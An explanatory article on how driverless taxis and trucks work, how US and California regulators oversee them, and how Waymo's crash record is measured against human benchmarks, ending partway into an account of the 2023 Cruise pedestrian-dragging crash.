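# Self-driving taxis, trucks and buses: how their safety is shown, regulated and tested on the road

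## How driverless vehicles work and who is responsible for their safety

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which hardware and software, usually called the automated driving system (ADS), do all of the driving, with no person at the wheel or standing by to take over. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. By 2026, people could hail driverless cars in ten US cities, and driverless trucks were hauling freight on some interstate highways, according to the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), a safety report by Motional, a Boston robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai.

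A human driver passes a test, gets a licence and is then responsible for how they drive. This system doesn't suit software well, because the same program may drive a thousand cars at once, it changes with every update, and the company that wrote it usually knows far more about it than any examiner could. Regulators have therefore had to find substitutes for the driving test, and these depend on a few technical ideas.

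### The SAE levels

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs the "dynamic driving task". This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

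| Level | Name | Who drives | Who copes when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | A person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | A person, with sustained help in steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | A person, supervising a system that handles both | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, under stated conditions | A person, when the system asks |
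| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under stated conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, without such limits | The system |

The levels describe the roles that the driver and the driving system are designed to have, not how well they perform them. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the driver's role. A vehicle can qualify as Level 4 even if it can drive itself only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. No Level 5 vehicles exist.

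For safety, the most important difference is between Level 2 and Level 4. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which anyone can buy, are Level 2 systems. The driver has to stay alert throughout, even though the ride may feel much like a robotaxi to a passenger. IIHS points out that this brings its own dangers, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers come to trust the system too much. A Level 2 system's crash record reflects the driver and the software together. It leaves out every mistake the driver caught, so it can't show what the software would have done alone. A Level 4 taxi or truck has no supervising driver, so its designers have to plan for every failure without one.

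At Level 3, which is in between, the person may stop watching but must take over on request. The system only has to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. Level 3 vehicles are very rare.

### One trip through the system

When someone orders a robotaxi, fleet software assigns a car, and the car receives a destination and a route over a stored map. The map works well as long as its roads are open. Motional's report describes the steps that follow, which are broadly typical of the industry. The company's own public service in Las Vegas still had human supervision when it published the report.

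The map records lane geometry, traffic controls and the places where people walk. To use the map, the car must first work out its own position on it, which is called localisation. It does this using satellite positioning, motion sensors and its view of its surroundings. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by metres, enough to show the car in the wrong lane.

Driverless vehicles use three kinds of sensor to monitor the road. Cameras pick up colour and signs. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure distance and shape, and radar does something similar with radio waves. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the vehicle can still detect objects on one side if a sensor there is blocked or broken. Range matters most at high speed. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, says its lidar reaches more than 492 yards, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint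 ahead of driverless truck debut*. That gives a truck travelling at 65 mph about 15 seconds of warning.

Software then merges the sensor data into a three-dimensional picture and labels objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signals. It tracks each moving object and predicts where it will probably go next. A planning program uses these predictions to choose a manoeuvre and a path, and a control program turns the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. This cycle repeats continuously. In Motional's design, a separate emergency braking system with its own sensors and hardware runs alongside as a backup to avoid hitting something ahead.

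Self-driving software can easily detect a delivery van blocking the lane, but deciding how to respond is harder. The software must work out whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue, whether the oncoming driver is slowing to make room, and whether it is acceptable to cross the centre line at that moment. If it mistakes a parked van for queuing traffic, the taxi will wait behind it indefinitely, even though no sensor or brake has failed. Such ambiguity is less common on highways than on city streets, but a truck at highway speed needs far more room to stop.

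### When the system cannot go on

If a part fails in a Level 4 vehicle, or the vehicle meets conditions its designers did not plan for, the system must bring it, without human help, to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

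Stopping safely after a fault requires backup systems. Motional duplicates braking, steering and power supply so that a single fault does not leave the vehicle unable to stop. If a failure disables the automated driving system (ADS) itself, some vehicles have a cruder function that brakes to a halt in the lane. Many difficulties can be resolved without these measures, because a person elsewhere can advise the vehicle while the ADS keeps driving (remote assistance).

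A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current lane of travel, because the definition requires only a lower risk of a crash. A car that stops in front of a fire station may therefore have done what its designers intended. California requires somewhat more under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulation that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) administers. An applicant for a deployment permit must explain how its vehicle will, as far as practicable, move a safe distance out of the active lanes.

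### The operational design domain

A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and times of day for which its makers designed it. Any claim that a driverless vehicle is safe applies only within that domain.

For example, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a very broad domain for taxis. The domain the DMV approved on November 21, 2025 covered freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways within a mapped area of California, at all speed limits and all hours. It included rain and fog, in which the cars tend to slow down. It excluded driverless operation when snow or ice was widespread on the road. Waymo can narrow these conditions for some or all of its cars at any time, for instance to keep them off certain roads in bad weather.

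Other developers have asked for much narrower approval. According to the permit list of California DMV (2026), Nuro has approval to deploy in two counties at 25 to 35 mph in fair weather, and Mercedes-Benz has approval to deploy on certain freeways by day at up to 40 mph.

A truck's domain tends to follow particular roads. Aurora started commercial service in April 2025, and Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* describes how the domain has grown with each software release. The first release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added driving at night, and the third added Fort Worth to El Paso. The fourth extended the route to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth, which is farther than one human driver may legally drive in one shift. Aurora kept an observer in the cab on that route at first.

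A narrow domain makes a system easier to test, but traffic is sometimes diverted outside it. For example, police may close a highway and send everyone down a side road. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which justified the state's new rules, notes that such a detour may lie outside a truck's domain, so the truck may have to stop instead of following the other vehicles.

Even within a broad approved domain, a vehicle can meet a scene that its software cannot interpret. Terms such as "all roadway types" and "all times of day" do not specify whether it can follow a police officer's hand signals or get through a badly marked building site. Waymo acknowledges in its filing that its trained drivers, when aboard, are more likely to take over in atypical traffic.

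### Three different questions about safety

Arguments about driverless vehicles often go wrong because people are answering different questions.

One question is whether driverless vehicles crash less than people do. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes of a kind that people would normally report to the police. This is strong evidence, but only for Waymo. The federal crash reporting order requires operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage. Waymo was the only company in the study that did so for its driverless vehicles.

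Crash statistics don't measure whether the vehicles obey traffic law and the people directing traffic, since a car that runs a red light at an empty junction adds nothing to them. Until recently, California police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke the law. From July 1, 2026, they may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits. Companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of the message, and must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

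Another measure of a driverless vehicle's performance is whether it finishes its trip without obstructing other traffic. A taxi that stops whenever it is unsure could have an excellent crash record and still hold up buses and ambulances. Delaying an ambulance can harm a patient, but collision reports don't record that harm. California now collects figures on "vehicle immobilizations" alongside collisions, hard braking and miles travelled. A company applying to deploy a Level 4 system must supply a year of these figures.

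Good results on one question are weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, an operator might lower its crash rate by making its vehicles so cautious that they obstruct the traffic around them.

### Who decides what in the United States

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have regulated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, oversees recalls and collects crash reports. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the standards. NHTSA does not inspect each model before sale, but it can act afterwards if a vehicle does not comply. If a vehicle cannot meet a standard without a steering wheel and pedals, a company that wants to leave them out needs an exemption from NHTSA.

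In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it or use it on the road. American makers instead certify their own vehicles and answer for them later.

States control licensing, traffic law and the conditions under which vehicles may operate, and they use those powers differently. In Texas, the Department of Public Safety collects plans for how police and firefighters should deal with each company's vehicles. Its *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed plans from 16 companies in February 2026. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, for a driverless truck, covers how to recognise the truck, tell whether it is driving itself and disengage the system, which includes pulling out the red and yellow parking brake buttons.

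California has the most elaborate system, and it reflects the division of authority between the federal government and the states. An applicant must certify that its vehicle meets the federal standards or show that NHTSA has exempted it. It must also certify that the driving system meets federal standards "if any", which allows for the possibility that none exist. The state's DMV then decides whether and where the vehicle may drive.

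A company can go through three stages. It first tests with a safety driver, which it may do on any public road in the state. It may then test with nobody at the wheel, in places and conditions the DMV has approved. The third stage is deployment, which covers commercial service and public use outside a testing programme. Under the 2026 rules, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage that applies to it, and a heavy truck must complete 500,000. An applicant for deployment must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The applicant must also show that it can pay damages after a crash and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their stated domain. Changing the operating limits of an existing permit generally requires another 25,000 miles of testing for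 a light vehicle and an updated safety case.

Few companies reach the deployment stage. In autumn 2026 the California DMV listed 26 companies with permission to test with a driver, six to test without one, and four to deploy: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Mercedes-Benz did not need permission to test without a driver, because its freeway system is Level 3 and keeps a person in the driver's seat. Tesla's robotaxi company had permission only to test with a driver.

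A company with a DMV deployment permit still needs separate authority to run a taxi service from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. The commission issues its own pilot and deployment permits, each for service with or without a driver. The DMV approved an earlier set of changes to Waymo's operations on March 17, 2025, and the commission approved them on May 1. The next expansion took longer. The DMV approved it in November 2025, but Waymo also had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the commission, and the disposition letter from CPUC (2026) is dated August 14, 2026, almost nine months later.

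## Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. The company calls these rider-only miles, although many of the cars had no rider. Waymo publishes the mileage for each city on a web page, the Safety Impact Data Hub. The page also has a list of the crashes and an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same places (the human benchmark). Anyone can download the files and redo the calculations.

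The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's 2021 crash reporting order. The order covers bumps that most people would never report, so Waymo focuses on outcomes that both its own reports and police records capture fairly well. Waymo counts every crash with one of these outcomes, whoever caused it.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
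|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the benchmark driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with an injury, 55 of them serious or fatal. The results for injuries of any kind vary a good deal by city:

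| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 everywhere, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Most of the gap between San Francisco's 90% and Los Angeles's 65% therefore comes from differences in human drivers' rates.

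Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies even more by crash type than by city. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the benchmark of about 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the benchmark of 169, and these crashes make up about half of its injury crashes. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a benchmark of 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with a benchmark of 65.

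Waymo's *New Study*, a company summary of earlier results, attributes the intersection figure largely to the software's ability to detect and respond to drivers running red lights. A car waiting at a light can do much less to avoid being hit from behind. Intersections are among the most complicated places in a city, so the figure is some evidence against the idea that city complexity in itself makes driverless cars crash.

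### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers described the basic method in the journal article *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). They took police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage from state records for the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. Both articles were peer-reviewed.

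The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone has the same crash rate as each of them, but it will look twice as bad if it is compared with one crash in 200 miles. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually count crashes. For the United States in 2022, police records give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

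Drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This correction is probably the least certain part of the benchmark, because the estimate is national, reporting habits differ between places, and nobody has a good confidence interval for it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

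Another adjustment accounts for where in the city the cars drive. People crash more often per mile in dense districts, and robotaxis go where their customers are. Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore divided each area into small cells and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there. If people crashed six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and Waymo did three quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

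Many of these choices follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025 as a guide to studies of this kind. It recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million, also a gain of 250,000, cuts it by only a quarter.

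Waymo (2025) stopped comparing crashes of all severities, which it already considered its least trustworthy comparison, because of a change in the Standing General Order. Operators originally had to report any property damage. Under an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, they can leave out a crash without injuries if the damage is no more than $1,000, unless the crash involved a single vehicle or the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle. Waymo therefore need not report a crash in which another driver does $600 of damage to a waiting Waymo, but must report one in which its own car does that much damage to someone else's. No human crash data follow the same rule. The injury and airbag comparisons continue, because operators must still report all of those crashes.

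### Working the serious-injury figure by hand

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is the most impressive number in the record, but it rests on the fewest events. Waymo gives the more exact figure as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes than expected. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives about 58 expected crashes, so 3 actually happened. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

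With a count this small, luck could easily have made it one or six. The usual way to allow for luck is to treat the count as a Poisson variable, which is the standard model for rare, independent events. If the true average over this distance is m, the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. An exact 95% interval contains the values of m under which a count of three would not be too surprising:

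- At the upper end, m is so high that three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025 gives m = 8.77.
- At the lower end, m is so low that three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives m = 0.62.

Compared with 58 expected crashes, these limits correspond to reductions of 85% and 99%. The calculation treats the 58 as exact, which is reasonable as far as chance goes because the human crash counts are large and come from billions of miles of driving in these cities. The benchmark could still be wrong for other reasons, but it would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

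I'd worry more about the count of three, except that it has a lot of room to grow before the conclusion changes.

 Waymo includes a crash only when a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks a case as unknown until it obtains that report. In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account. At least four more reports of serious injuries followed between July and October:

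- In Los Angeles, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.
- In the Miami Beach report, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo.
- In a second Los Angeles report, an SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo that was slowing down to yield.
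- In the Atlanta report, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped.

Even if police reports confirm all five crashes and none is already in the count, 8 crashes against 58 would still be a reduction of 86%, without counting the miles Waymo has driven since June. According to Waymo's own accounts, another driver set off each of the five crashes.

The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes has also stayed high as the miles have accumulated. It was 85% over 56.7 million miles, 92% over 170 million in the March update from Waymo (2026), and 94% over 220 million in Waymo's June update. But each update includes all the earlier miles and pools every version of the software, so the cumulative figure would be slow to show if a new release drove worse than the old ones.

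### The insurance institute's study

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) is the best outside check on Waymo's record, with a headline figure of 68% fewer crashes. It used the same federal crash reports as Waymo, but dealt with the reporting problem by excluding driverless crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, whereas Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards.

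The researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, those that weren't really crashes (such as a parking gate coming down on a car), and two whose narratives were too incomplete. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, or 22% of the 736.

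Waymo accounted for 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no driver in the car. Those 64 occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% without correcting for unreported human crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

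Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their sorting against how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement. The reports mentioned it in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the sorting was sensible and, if anything, biased against the driverless cars.

The study also separates front-to-rear crashes by which car hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, Waymo's driverless cars hit the car in front twice, and other drivers hit them from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than for human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. This doesn't fit well with the suspicion that robotaxis brake so erratically that other drivers often run into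 them.

The study also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates for either company without full mileage figures. They want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and location.

Comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash, partly avoids this problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the narratives of 828 crashes from all operators into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another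 vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar with Waymo excluded, but it was based on so few crashes that the interval runs from 0 to 45. This is only a hint that other fleets share Waymo's pattern, and their crash rates still can't be determined.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things and use different groups of drivers for comparison.

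Part of the gap comes from counting different types of crash. The 35% covers everything that a reasonable person might report, including dented doors. In the same study, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human drivers' rate of 1.27.

Most of the remaining gap between the two benchmarks comes from the areas they cover. Waymo's driverless cars operated roughly within the city of San Francisco during the study period, but the human figures Teoh and colleagues used cover the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's benchmark accounts for its cars driving in the busiest districts. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Before the correction for unreported crashes it is about 4.6, which is still more than three times the figure Teoh and colleagues used.

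Gaps in police records may add to the difference. According to Waymo, Californian police data leave out many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. This can't be the main explanation, though, because the human rate was 4.01 crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 2.40 in San Francisco, under the same state's rules.

Chance matters here too. Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes in San Francisco where the human rate predicts about 38. An exact Poisson interval around 25 gives a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%. (The same study's result for Austin, where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, rests on two crashes and means almost nothing.)

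The local benchmark is the better match for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive across San Francisco, but it depends on more modelling, done by Waymo, the company with the most to gain. The wider comparison is cruder and probably biased against Waymo, yet its cars still do better than human drivers.

### Insurance claims

Both approaches count crashes regardless of who caused them. Claims against a driver's liability insurance come closer to measuring responsibility, because a liability insurer generally pays when its own customer is at fault. They also don't depend on what people tell the police.

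The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In that study, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

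The second study also tested whether Waymo did better only because its cars were newer. Swiss Re built a separate benchmark from human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions against this benchmark were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little. Swiss Re's data are independent of the crash reports, but Waymo researchers co-wrote the study, and outsiders can't easily inspect insurance records.

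### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to produce useful statistics. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the minimum in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If the true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below F, that chance has to be no more than 5%, which gives:

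n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is 275 million miles. Dividing 3 by F gives approximately the same result.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the formula no longer applies because it holds only when there have been no deaths. According to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, killing a 27-year-old man. Police arrested the Tesla's driver. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash has to count because the human benchmark also includes people hit by speeding drivers while stopped at red lights.

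Waymo's vehicles were therefore in at least one fatal crash through June 2026. The number is probably no more than three, since Waymo's three serious-injury crashes include any fatal ones, although another could have gone uncounted if its police report was missing. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and the end of 2024.

Each fatal crash raises the distance a fleet must cover to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. After one, the fleet needs enough miles that human drivers would be expected to have 4.74 fatal crashes, up from 3.00 if it had none. Over that distance, a human-like rate would produce one or no fatal crashes only 5% of the time. The right human rate is also higher than RAND's. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is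 based on vehicles in fatal crashes, which is the right measure for a fleet comparison, while RAND's is based on deaths on all American roads.

| Fatal crashes so far | Expected count needed | Miles needed at RAND's rate | Miles needed at the IIHS study's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 286 million |
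| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the higher rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo has been in one, it has driven far enough to show a lower rate. If it has been in two, the evidence falls just short of showing that, and if it has been in three, well short. These numbers are rough because the human rate isn't adjusted for where Waymo drives. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. In the meantime, it points to simulations of past fatal crashes, which are a different kind of evidence.

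### Objections to the record

A common objection to Waymo's injury comparison is that an empty car has nobody in it to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes involved empty cars, and that these were less likely to cause injuries. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag point is the stronger reply, since comparing airbag deployments shows the same 82% reduction as comparing injuries.

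In Jang's sample, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those involving occupied driverless cars. As a rough estimate, if all Waymo's crashes had injured people at the higher rate, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Also dropping the correction for unreported human crashes would reduce that gap to about 59%.

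Another objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that a lower crash rate than the average human's doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It has compared its software in simulation with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road, but nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate for such drivers to compare with. This seems to me the most important gap in the evidence.

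Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' over about one million driverless miles, while Cruise's was much higher. A million miles is a very small sample, and Waymo says no public data exist for repeating the comparison across a wide range of outcomes. Still, the difference between the two companies shows why Waymo's record can't be taken to represent the whole industry.

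The record also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show whether the cars handle freeways as well as cities. Waymo doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and so meet most of the hard situations a person faces in a lifetime. That is plausible for situations like a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, but the argument doesn't apply to icy hills.

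Critics also worry that cheap robotaxis will increase traffic. The effect on crashes depends on what the robotaxi trips replace. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey removes no human driving, so it can only add to the number of crashes. Waymo therefore miscalculates when it responds that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

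Finally, the comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo includes crashes in which someone hits a robotaxi that has stopped unexpectedly. But to match police records, it excludes those in which nothing touches its car, such as a collision between two drivers swerving round a stalled Waymo. Near misses don't count either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). The child had minor injuries, so the crash belongs in the injury figures. That same month, according to NTSB, a Waymo in Austin drove past a school bus with its stop arms out, but it hit no one, so the incident didn't affect the crash rate.

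## The Cruise pedestrian crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was then Waymo's main rival in the city.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) published both reports that January, with much of the engineering detail blacked out. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on them for two analyses, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

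For months before the crash, city officials had complained about robotaxis blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency crews. In August, a week after the CPUC expanded Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers, one of its cars failed to yield to a fire truck and collided with it. The DMV then limited how many cars Cruise could run.

### The crash, second by second

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled. The times and speeds below come from Exponent, except the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's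 graphs.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
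| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. At night, people take two to three seconds to respond to something unexpected, and braking from the Cruise car's speed takes just over a second more. Together, these take longer than the 2.9 seconds that remained after the Nissan hit her.

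A computer can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had begun braking when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It began braking about half a second later. Exponent's calculation is hard to reconcile with its summary, which says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds before she landed.

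Koopman puts more weight on what the robotaxi did before anyone was hurt. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. At 15 mph the robotaxi needed only about a second to stop, so it would have had ample time if its software had recognised the danger.

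### Why the car drove on

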